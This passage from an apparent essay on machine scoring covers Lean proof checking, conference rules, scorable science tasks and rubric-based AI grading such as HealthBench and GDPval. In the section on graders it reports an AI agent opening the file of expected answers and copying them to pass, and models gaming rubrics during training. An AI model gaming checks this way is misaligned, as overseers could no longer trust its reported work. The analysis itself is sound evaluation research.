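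But Lean's guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may differ from the theorem people had in mind. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes a Lean version that looks right but allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero. It is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempted proof.

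People notice that kind of error when nobody can prove the statement. An error that weakens a statement is more dangerous. If a slip had limited the theorem to *n* = 3, a case mathematicians settled long ago, Lean would have accepted a proof, and a careless reader might have thought it covered the whole theorem.

Buzzard recommends asking four questions about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. Does the formal statement match the intended theorem? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? (Lean has had at least one such bug.)

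Checking the statement can take a lot of work. When the AI company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, the definitions needed to understand the statement ran to about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He also looked at 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. In about 38 of them, the code doesn't include a statement of the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

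A readable proof published alongside the Lean code may also differ from the proof that Lean checked. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. They found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, so the Lean check did not show that the written argument worked.

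Formal checking can also improve a mathematician's own work. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026), a forensic psychiatrist, describes submitting a 60-page proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer thought the proof was very unlikely to be right but suggested formalizing it in Lean. Fukui spent months on the formalization with AI coding agents but could not get one step to pass Lean's check.

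The manuscript had shown that certain expressions were not squares of polynomials, but its argument needed their values never to be square numbers. The first claim does not imply the second. For example, *t*² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but at *t* = 0 it equals 1, which is a square. Fukui found the mistake himself when Lean required him to write down the missing claim as a separate assumption and he saw that the manuscript never proved it.

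### What Thurston wanted from a proof

Computers had raised doubts about the purpose of proof long before Lean. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used one to prove that four colours are enough for any map. The program checked more cases than a person could check by hand, and many mathematicians were uneasy about the proof. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston attributed their unease to a desire to understand the proof as well as to know that the theorem was true.

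Thurston thought it was better to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics than to assume they make progress by proving theorems. On this view, a proof is valuable largely for what other people can do once they understand it. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) imagines a machine producing a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have learned that the theorem was true, but would still have had to discover everything that made the later human proof important.

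*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that Thurston was also defending his own work. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had warned against speculative mathematics and used one of Thurston's results as an example, calling it a grand insight whose proof he never fully published. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they wrote that Thurston was a mathematician of extraordinary power and should be careful about generalising from his own experience to other people's needs. Their objection is reasonable because a less gifted reader may be unable to tell whether a sketch can be turned into a full proof.

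In 1994 mathematicians seldom had to choose between a reliable proof and an understandable one. Writing out a full argument usually required understanding it well, and readers could learn from the result. AI systems can now produce reliable proofs that no one understands.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

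On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper, explaining that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many pages at one a minute, eight hours a day, would take over 500 days.

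Checking the proof took about a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checkers accepted it. Two other tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was identical to Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Mathlib is a shared library of definitions and theorems that human experts review.

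Alpöge's proof was easier to trust because those experts had written the statement years earlier. Writing it had needed care, because the zeta function has no finite value at *s* = 1 but Lean assigns it one anyway. Fukui recounts that an early version of the statement depended on this arbitrary value. If that value had been zero, the hypothesis would have been trivially false in Lean. Two mathematicians showed that it was about −0.98, and the current statement excludes *s* = 1 altogether.

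No such statement existed for OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. A committee of five experts examined the result, and Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Lean had correctly verified the original theorem, but it took physicists and mathematicians to see this weakness. The committee then wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

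### Understanding a proof after the check

Fukui uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why it is true. He argues that people can't apply a method to the next problem until they understand it. He also thinks mathematicians get little reward for closing the gap, because a guide to someone else's proof doesn't count as a theorem.

People still began quickly to make the proof easier to understand, and they could take the theorem's truth as settled. Within five days of Alpöge's release, others had produced a version of the proof about 150 times shorter. A 265-page guide for human readers also appeared, but it reduces the central inequality to 13 assumptions that it doesn't prove. Three mathematicians proposed a public collaboration to write a complete readable proof.

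Such work can get far in a few weeks. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games conjecture with a Lean certificate. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for much of her career, found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", according to her husband, Aaronson, in *Shtetl-Optimized*.

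By the end of the month she had studied the proof with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture. She then gave two whiteboard talks on it, and Aaronson, in *Podcast about the Topic*, writes that she probably understood it as well as anyone did. This supports the hopeful view that checking a result by machine frees people to work on understanding it. But few theorems have so many experts willing to set aside other work, and it may take much longer for anyone to work through an unreadable proof of a less famous result.

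In January 2025, Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* made a similar prediction about referees. Once AI could translate written proofs into Lean, referees would spend less time checking details and more time deciding whether a theorem or technique merited publication. Fukui lists five things that editors ask a referee to judge: whether the proof is correct, whether it proves what the paper claims, whether the result matters, whether others can understand it, and, indirectly, who deserves credit. In his account, Lean takes over all of the first job and part of the second. Referees still do the rest, and how much time they can give each paper depends on how many papers arrive.

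### Credit for earlier work

A proof in Lean must specify the theorems it depends on, but it can pass every check without naming the people who discovered those theorems or whose failed attempts suggested the right approach. Douglas and colleagues found that the Yang–Mills submission did not properly credit the earlier work its construction is based on. Moshkovitz made a related complaint that the Unique Games paper's citations were "often irrelevant and confusing".

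Some people objected when the Yang–Mills committee held back OpenAI's material while it checked the proof and its attribution. On 25 November, the committee released the rest of the material, marked as unassessed, with a list of the problems it knew of. It still thinks a short delay is useful, but wants the physics community to decide the policy. It will continue to review whether claimed proofs treat earlier authors fairly. Its members include Arthur Jaffe, who argued with Thurston about rigour three decades earlier.

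### How theoretical computer scientists changed their rules

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, its 99-member programme committee concluded that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. The committee expected too many papers to discuss properly, more mediocre papers, and talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions about their results. After what it calls intense debates, it voted for several experimental rules for the 2027 conference.

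| Rule | The committee's main reasons |
|---|---|
| Each author may submit at most five papers | To leave enough time to discuss each paper |
| Authors are named | Authors should stand behind their work, and names make it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest |
| Submissions are public | To discourage unfinished drafts and let reviewers use AI without breaching confidentiality |
| An author explains each paper in a video | To check that the authors understand the result and can present it |
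| Authors and reviewers may use AI, with disclosure | AI can help with research, writing and checking |

The two previous conferences each received about 800 submissions. The committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without the new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665. The limit may have kept the number from rising further, but the total isn't enough to tell by how much, or how many of the papers AI wrote.

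The video is the most direct attempt to examine something that Lean can't. It lasts 20 to 30 minutes and covers why the problem matters, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties the authors overcame. Authors may use AI to help with the slides, but a listed author must give the talk and appear on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch it, though STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

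A recorded talk is still a proxy for understanding. An author could rehearse a script written by AI, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask why a step works. The rule may also penalise good mathematicians who are poor speakers. STOC will announce its decisions in February 2027, so it is too early to know whether the videos help reviewers identify authors who don't understand their papers.

Hiring committees have a similar problem. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, points out that computer science departments were counting papers long before AI could write them, and that young researchers responded by publishing work just good enough for a conference to accept. He repeats the saying "Deans can't read but they can count." As a department chair, he asked each job candidate to upload one paper for his colleagues to read, but he isn't sure they always read it.

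A group of theory faculty recommends that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, plus any number of earlier ones. They also want departments to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for example with a blackboard talk, which is a harder test than STOC's video because the audience can interrupt. Fortnow recommends the guidelines but asks why it took AI for the field to put quality over quantity.

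Some institutions changed how they assess researchers without waiting for AI. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts says that many hiring committees and funders in Europe already judge researchers on a few papers that the candidates choose. The practice isn't universal, and she has met committee members who still counted papers until someone reminded them of their institution's policy.

Fortnow expects people to adapt to new criteria too. He warns that once committees judge authors by their statements about AI, authors will write those statements carefully, perhaps even misleadingly. Recommendation letters were already hard to interpret because their writers praise everyone, and AI now seems to be writing many of the letters.

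In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026) urges institutions to announce which kinds of mathematical work they now want to encourage, and then to reward them. FOCS, another leading theory conference, is asking its community which of its traditional goals should remain priorities, such as selecting the best papers, spreading understanding and introducing young researchers to the field. The *FOCS community survey*, by Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, runs until January 2027. These mathematicians and computer scientists saw that a correct proof no longer implied that its author understood it, and they argued in public about what to do, which is nearly the opposite of silent redefinition.

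### Scorable tasks in empirical science

A proof checker works because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on measurements of the world. In medicine or psychology, as Fukui notes, a machine can re-run a published analysis, but it can't decide whether a measurement captured what the researchers said it did. AI developers have therefore looked for parts of scientific work that a program can score in some other way.

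*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built by Google researchers for "scorable tasks", in which scientific software receives a number for how well it performs. A language model writes and revises programs, and tree search uses their scores to select which to develop further. The researchers report expert-level results on tasks including analysing geographical data and predicting brain activity in zebrafish.

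In a simplified version of the zebrafish task, with invented numbers, the actual activity of three neurons at the next moment is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. One program predicts 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so its average error is 0.1. Another predicts 0.2, 0.6 and 0.85, so its average error is 0.05. The search would favour the second program and ask the model for variations on it. A scientist could repeat this thousands of times without reading any of the code.

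The score measures prediction, which is useful, but a neuroscientist may also want to know why the neurons behave as they do. The higher-scoring program might reflect how the neurons are connected, or it might exploit a quirk in the way the microscope recorded them. Testing on a new recording would catch a program that had memorised the old one, but if both recordings came from the same microscope, it might not catch one that relied on the quirk.

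The score can match the task's purpose much more closely on another of the Google tasks, calculating integrals numerically. The area under the curve (sin *x*)/*x* from zero to infinity is exactly π/2, for example, so a grader can measure how far a program's answer is from the true value. Users rarely care why the method works as long as it is accurate on the integrals they need.

The AI Scientist, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), automates more of the research process. It proposes ideas in machine learning, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. After each stage of experiments, it uses the best-performing version as the starting point for the next. A surprising failure that would teach a researcher something is less likely to be selected, unless the selection criteria also include what was learned from the failure.

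*Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* distinguishes between using automated review to catch clear faults, such as fake citations or results that can't be reproduced, and using it to judge scientific quality. A program can check whether researchers registered their plans in advance or kept their claims narrow, but research that meets both standards can still address a poor question. These checks can help a human reviewer, and the criticism applies only to treating them as sufficient.

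### Do scores change which questions scientists ask?

Scientists can probably publish sooner if they choose problems that a program can score. A program might test thousands of solutions to one problem overnight, while another problem might need a year of fieldwork and an argument about what the results mean. Mathematicians have a similar incentive to choose problems they can already state in Mathlib. Buzzard notes that one attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of code on top of the library before anyone could begin a proof.

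The evidence that this incentive has changed what scientists study is much weaker. Aygün and colleagues measured how well their system's programs performed, not which questions researchers dropped to use it. The growth in submissions to STOC shows that papers have become easier to write, but it is weak evidence of any change in their topics. A better test would compare the questions researchers took up before and after these tools arrived, both in fields where many problems have scores and where few do.

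The tools could also shift attention toward work that is hard to score. Aygün and colleagues built their system because writing software by hand often slows research down. An ecologist who no longer spends months on code could spend them in the field, or on a question that nobody knows how to score. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that asking what AI will do to mathematics makes mathematicians spectators. He thinks they should ask what they want to happen, which includes deciding for themselves what mathematics is worth doing.

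Researchers who need jobs and grants have less freedom to choose. In *What Counts as Impact?*, Turner (2026) quotes an essay in which the biologist Ran Blekhman writes that the scientific paper "has come loose from the science". Biologists have used papers to assess, fund, hire and promote one another for a century, and AI can now produce a plausible paper without any research. The ecologist may therefore spend the spare months on more papers, unless the people who award jobs and grants start asking for something else.

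## Professional work graded against written rubrics

A program can check a numerical integral against its true value, but a doctor's advice or a lawyer's memo has no such value. AI companies now grade such work with rubrics, lists of criteria with points attached, which a language model applies to each answer. Rubrics are the main reply to the worry that machine scoring narrows work, because experts can add a quality they care about if the grader misses it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes an example from mathematics, where some researchers use rubrics to penalise spurious reasoning that a check of the final answer would let through.

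### From a teacher's worry to a yes-or-no question

ImpactBench, released in October 2026, tests how AI models affect the people who use them. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) turned experts' concerns and 26 existing benchmarks into 809 metrics, each about behaviour that a reader could observe in a conversation. A language model drafted the metrics, and experts checked a sample against the original sources.

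One concern is that students who rely on AI without guidance learn less. ImpactBench therefore treats guiding a student towards an independent solution as beneficial, and completing the task without teaching the student as harmful. A yes-or-no criterion has to be more specific, as in this invented example: "The assistant asks the student to attempt a step before giving the full solution."

The criterion keeps an important part of the concern by separating tutoring from doing someone's homework. A satisfaction rating could be higher for doing the homework, since a student in a hurry may prefer the finished essay. A teacher who disagrees with the criterion can also see what to object to.

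But the criterion no longer covers whether the student learned anything, because nobody tests the student afterwards. ImpactBench has no real student, since another model plays the user for six turns. The criterion also treats all students alike, although one who has been stuck for an hour may learn most from a worked solution. An assistant could also meet it by writing "What would you try first?" and giving the whole solution in the next sentence.

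ImpactBench tested ten models in 48,540 conversations. The models showed the beneficial behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%. In 83.3% of the cases that outside experts reviewed, their majority view matched the AI grader's verdict. This agreement is good evidence that the grader can recognise the behaviours, but it isn't evidence that the behaviours help people.

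### How a rubric becomes a training reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train models as well as to test them. They work at Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI companies. For each of about 20,000 medical questions, a language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version of the method, the labels became weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, and an AI grader decided which criteria a response met:

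reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

The table applies these weights to an invented rubric for the tutoring example.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation is correct | 1.0 | yes | no |
| It asks the student to attempt a step first | 0.7 | no | yes |
| It avoids giving a bare answer with no explanation | 0.9 | yes | yes |
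| It suggests another problem for practice | 0.3 | yes | yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.76** | **0.66** |

Response B gives the student false information and still receives two-thirds of the available reward. Giving correctness more weight would widen the gap, but in any weighted sum, strengths can partly offset a serious fault.

In the reinforcement learning that followed, a small model wrote 16 responses to each question for the grader to score. The team compared several kinds of reward on 1,000 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark. A model trained on plain ratings from 1 to 10 scored 23.9%. One whose grader also saw a reference answer scored 31.7%, and one whose grader saw a rubric scored 35.9%. Training with rubrics written by physicians gave a similar score, 34.8%, but training with rubrics a model wrote without a reference answer gave only 32.0%. Using one generic list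 of criteria for every question also led to lower scores than using criteria specific to each question.

The same AI model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the responses in training and in the main test, so part of the improvement may come from learning what that grader scores highly. However, training with science rubrics also raised scores on GPQA-Diamond by up to 7% relative to training with plain ratings, and that gain can't come from fitting the grader because GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test with an answer key.

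### HealthBench and the doctors' disagreements

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a Chinese counterpart, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. A criterion can add points for useful content or subtract them for harmful content. GPT-4.1 checks each criterion separately, and the score is the net points divided by the maximum available.

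OpenAI also had physicians grade responses against 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, to compare their grades with the AI grader's. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgements. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, even though they only had to say whether a response met one written criterion.

Differences in how strict or lenient physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Most of the rest depended on the particular case. Physicians were much more likely to disagree when the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, but no more likely when the medical question had no settled answer. Giving graders more information might therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, though missing context explained only about 3% of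 the variation in disagreement.

GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, scoring 0.709 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested a different grader, Gemma-4-31B, on the same judgements. Gemma scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians.

A grader that agrees with doctors more often than they agree with one another is not necessarily a better judge. Suppose 80% of doctors would say that a response meets a criterion. Two doctors chosen at random will agree 68% of the time, but a grader that always gives the majority view will agree with a random doctor 80% of the time. It will also disagree with the other 20%, even when they have noticed something the majority missed.

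The comparison also covers only the criteria shared across conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade the AI summaries in Google's search results, and 85% of the criteria it applied were each written for a single conversation. These criteria make a rubric more sensitive than a general checklist, but the physicians' judgements don't show how reliably the grader applies them.

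### The professional version

In April 2026 OpenAI introduced HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases based on what clinicians ask AI to do: consultations, documentation and medical research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0 at launch, while physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. OpenAI built the test and sells the product, but it also made the test hard for models. About a third of the cases came from doctors trying to expose weaknesses, and OpenAI included extra difficult conversations.

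The doctors' score is harder to interpret. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that on the original HealthBench, unaided doctors scored below even the models from 2024, but could improve those models' answers by editing them. The doctors evidently knew things that the models had left out. Their own replies may have been short and omitted points the rubric rewarded. Whether that was a fault or a sensible choice depends on whether the patient needed those points.

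OpenAI now collects physicians' judgements continuously. According to its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and the company turns their feedback into new rubrics. The new rubrics can cover qualities that earlier ones missed, such as whether an answer sounds too confident.

### GDPval and work across 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, bases its main score on expert comparisons rather than rubrics. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet, a legal document or a design file. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared an AI model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. The experts judged the work of Claude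 Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, to be as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases.

Experts could respond to qualities that nobody had listed, including style and layout, and these affected the results. When the team told GPT-5 to check its formatting carefully, its success rate rose by five percentage points.

To save time, OpenAI also trained an AI grader to make the comparisons. It agreed with experts somewhat less than the experts agreed with one another. The table compares its results with those of two medical tests. The figures for MedHELM, which used several models as a jury, come from *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026).

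| Test | Measure | AI grader and experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, graded by Gemma-4-31B | macro F1 | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| MedHELM | intraclass correlation | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GDPval | average agreement | 65.7% | 70.8% |

The three measures are not comparable. On GDPval's measure, a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, so a gap of five points is larger than it looks. The low agreement among experts also suggests a limit on how well any grader can do. Software maintainers similarly disagree over which patches to accept.

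GDPval leaves out tasks that need a lot of unwritten knowledge or communication between people. It gives the model all the relevant context at the start, while a professional often has to work out what the client wants. OpenAI also marked 12 of the 220 tasks as unsuitable for the AI grader, partly because the grader can't use the internet or run most programming languages.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (November 2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues criticised GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy. The 206 tasks in GDPx, their newer rival benchmark, concentrate on fields where they expect the best models to be worth their price, such as chip design, law and biology, and leave out government and real estate. That suits buyers of expensive models, but it means that whether work gets measured depends partly on its value to AI customers.

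Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, although two of them lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. One research organisation's tasks can't represent the whole economy, but the result is a reason not to treat a high benchmark score as proof that a model can do a job.

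### What AI graders favour

Longer answers have an advantage under many rubrics. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length because length can sway automated grading. Grader bias accounts for part of this advantage, but a perfect grader would also tend to favor longer answers. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, 70% of the criteria described content to include and 30% described content to avoid. An answer that mentions everything will meet more of the criteria for inclusion, even if its length makes urgent advice, such as going to hospital, harder for a parent to find.

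AI graders may also favour work like their own. GDPval's grader is based on GPT-5, and it agreed less with experts when it judged the work of capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues note that this fits other evidence of models preferring their own responses. Changing the grader can therefore change the results, by an amount that is hard to predict. On HealthBench's shared criteria, *MeditronFO* found that its own grader scored one model's answers 6.4 points lower than OpenAI had reported, so it does not compare its scores with published ones.

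The way a test is scored can affect how models rank more than the quality the test is named after. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. If two tests of different qualities both use an AI grader, a model could do well on both partly because it writes in a way that such graders score highly.

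### Why some firms went back to programs

Some companies, including Scale AI, have returned to ordinary software for part of this grading, according to The Information's *How Companies Are Using Old-School Software to Grade AI Agents*. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using office tasks from Scale AI's training data. The paper's AI grader scored three identical copies of one piece of work 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while a program gave all three the same score. Programs are also cheaper to run, and persuasive wording in the work cannot change their verdicts.

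The AI grader also gave credit for content it had not received. It scored a correct financial memo at only 0.5 because the system had passed it the text without the charts. It still marked the criteria about the charts as met, while reporting that it could not verify them. When the team added a model that could read the images, the score rose to 0.98.

Weak graders of either kind can reward an agent for work it hasn't done. Shi and colleagues found rubrics under which a blank template or an unedited original file scored over 80%, and others that gave credit for copying the instructions into the document. One agent that had to write two financial risk reports opened the file containing the expected answers, copied them word for word and passed. Training on such a score would make the agent more likely to look for the answer file without making it better at assessing risk. Shi and colleagues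 don't say how common these cases were.

Their test of programs was even less reassuring. Coding models wrote 603 checking programs, all of which gave full marks to the correct reference answers. For each of 38 tasks, the team then changed the most important number in the finished document, an error that would make it useless. None of the programs failed the altered version. Twenty-five still gave full marks, and the other 13 took off between 0.4% and 10.7%, because the wrong number was only one item in a long weighted list.

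Scale AI now starts with rubrics written by people, turns the items that a program can check reliably into code and leaves the rest to an AI grader. It recommends requiring work to get the central facts right before it can earn any points. Similarly, *ClinConsensus* gives no credit to a response that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria. But neither approach helps unless somebody correctly identifies what is essential.

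Another option is to change the rubric during training. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI* reports that rubrics revised by comparing the model's latest responses worked better than fixed ones written by people, and reduced gaming among high-scoring responses. Changing the rubric makes it harder for a model to exploit one list for long, but also harder for an expert to know which criteria the model learned from.

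### The case for simple rules

Psychologists made a strong case for explicit scoring long before language models existed. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with simple formulas, on questions such as who would succeed in training or commit another crime. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of the studies. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 136 studies. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially more accurate in a third to a half of the studies, and experts were substantially more accurate in 6% to 16%.

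Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that the formula works without carefully chosen weights. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of graduate applicants had a correlation of only 0.19 with the ratings professors later gave the same students. An equally weighted sum of test scores, college grades and the quality of the applicant's college had a correlation of 0.48. In hiring, a 2013 analysis by Nathan Kuncel and colleagues found that combining the available information by formula predicted job performance much better than combining it by judgement.

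Dawes thought that people were good at choosing which facts to consider and bad at combining them. An expert may weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next, or give too much weight to one vivid detail, while a formula weighs them the same way every time. Rubrics divide the work similarly, with experts choosing the criteria and a fixed rule adding up the points.

*Rubrics as Rewards* supports half of this argument. With a rubric, graders of every size were better at picking a doctor-approved answer over a deliberately altered one. But Gunjal and colleagues got their best training results when the grader read the whole rubric and gave an overall rating, instead of adding up fixed weights. They set the weights by hand and trained one small model, so this doesn't refute Dawes, but it suggests that his advice about adding may not apply to AI graders.

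The older research compared predictions with later outcomes, such as a student's progress or a new arrest, so both the expert and the formula could turn out to be wrong. On HealthBench, physicians' opinions are the standard, so a high score can't show that grading medical advice by rubric is better than a physician's judgment. Dawes's formula also used existing grades and test scores, whereas an AI grader first has to assess whether an answer is clear or suitably cautious.

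A model in training adjusts to its rubric over thousands of rounds. Most of those studies involved no such adjustment, and the Oregon applicants had not adapted to Dawes's formula in this way. Goodhart's law may therefore be a greater threat to a rubric used in training than it was to the formula.

Meehl recognised that a formula can miss a decisive fact. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Unlike a general formula, a rubric written for one conversation can allow for unusual facts that its author knows about. Meehl also warned that experts find such exceptions too often, and make their predictions worse by overriding the formula.

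Researchers could test medical rubrics in Meehl's way by following people who received advice from an AI model and seeing whether the rubric's score or a doctor's overall impression better predicted who got the right care in time. HealthBench can't supply that evidence because models generated most of its conversations, which leaves no patients to follow.

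## Which qualities drop out, and why

The evidence for the other seven cases also has gaps, though not all in the same place. The table compares what each score was for, what it counted and what changed.

| Case | Stated purpose | What the grader counts | What weakened | What improved | Who set the score, and who could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law schools and the U.S. News ranking | Help applicants choose a good school | Test scores, reputation, jobs, bar exam results | Aid for poorer students, distinctive missions | Public comparison; since 2023, more weight on graduates' results | The magazine; schools, through a boycott |
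| English family doctors paid by computer-extracted indicators | Better care | Coded entries in patients' records | Some unpaid care, relative to its earlier trend; continuity, slightly | Record-keeping, diabetic eye screening | The NHS and doctors' negotiators; doctors, but hardly patients |
| Student writing marked by computer | Show how well students write | Features that predict human readers' marks | The chance that a reader notices something unusual | Cost, speed, the amount of writing in lessons | The state agency; districts, by asking for rescoring |
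| Coding agents judged by automated tests | Software that works and that others can maintain | Hidden tests | Readability, fit with the project | Working fixes, speed | Benchmark designers; AI companies and researchers, through audits |
| Customer-service chatbots paid per resolved conversation | Solve customers' problems | Thanks, silence or an AI grader's verdict | Knowledge of who gave up | The seller's reason to improve the product | The seller; the buyer, but not the customer |
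| Government phone lines answered by bots | Help callers | Speed of answer, calls answered | Work on letters at the IRS; the visibility of failed calls | Shorter waits, fewer busy messages | The agencies; auditors and Congress |
| Mathematics and science with automatic checkers | True results that people understand | A valid formal proof, or a program's accuracy | The link between proving a result and understanding it; credit | Certainty, speed | Experts who write the formal statement; anyone able to read it |
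| Professional work graded against written rubrics | Sound advice and useful documents | Points for listed criteria | Brevity, the weight of a single decisive fault | Explicit standards that experts can criticise | AI companies and the experts they hire; rarely patients or clients |

Some of these losses are much more certain than others. The evidence for the shortfall in unpaid medical care comes from a large set of patients' records, but nobody has counted how often human markers saved an odd but brilliant essay from a low mark. People tend to study a score after somebody has complained about it, so published cases probably make scoring look more harmful than it usually is.

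### Effects that show only later

Most graders score work soon after it is done, so they miss anything that takes months to appear. Coding is the best-documented example. Maintainers would have refused roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, often because of poor code quality. That is good evidence that the tests missed maintainability, but the evidence of later harm is weak. A study that followed merged code for 90 days found that agents' code needed no more follow-up work per changed line than human code.

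Damage may take far longer than ninety days to appear. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) retells an example from James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*. In the eighteenth century, German foresters began planting timber trees at precise intervals, which made a forest easier to measure and more profitable. Timber production rose, and the method became the world standard for the next century. But the foresters had also removed the undergrowth, which had sheltered birds and insects and fed the soil. The new forests were more vulnerable to storms and disease, but this became clear only after several generations. Schmer-Galunder uses the story as an analogy for AI. It can't show that software will go the same way, but it is a reason not to rely on a good early record where damage would be slow to appear.

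The *U.S. News* law school rankings are an exception to this pattern. A third of the formula now depends on employment ten months after graduation, and the formula also counts graduates who eventually pass the bar exam. *U.S. News* can wait for those results because it publishes the rankings once a year. A company can't wait that long when it has to grade thousands of responses in every round of training.

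### Relationships and trust

The evidence that scoring damages relationships is fairly thin, though critics often say that it does. The decline in English patients' access to their usual doctor was small and had other possible causes. Law schools' careers advisers are well placed to describe how their own jobs changed, but interviews with them can't show how much students lost.

Machine checking can make personal trust less necessary in mathematics, and few mathematicians would regret that. People who had no particular reason to trust Levent Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude could accept the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis because several independently written checkers had accepted it. But a patient's trust in a doctor does more than give the patient confidence in the treatment. It may also be why the patient mentions a problem at all, and a program that checks the treatment can't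 replace that.

### Fit with local circumstances

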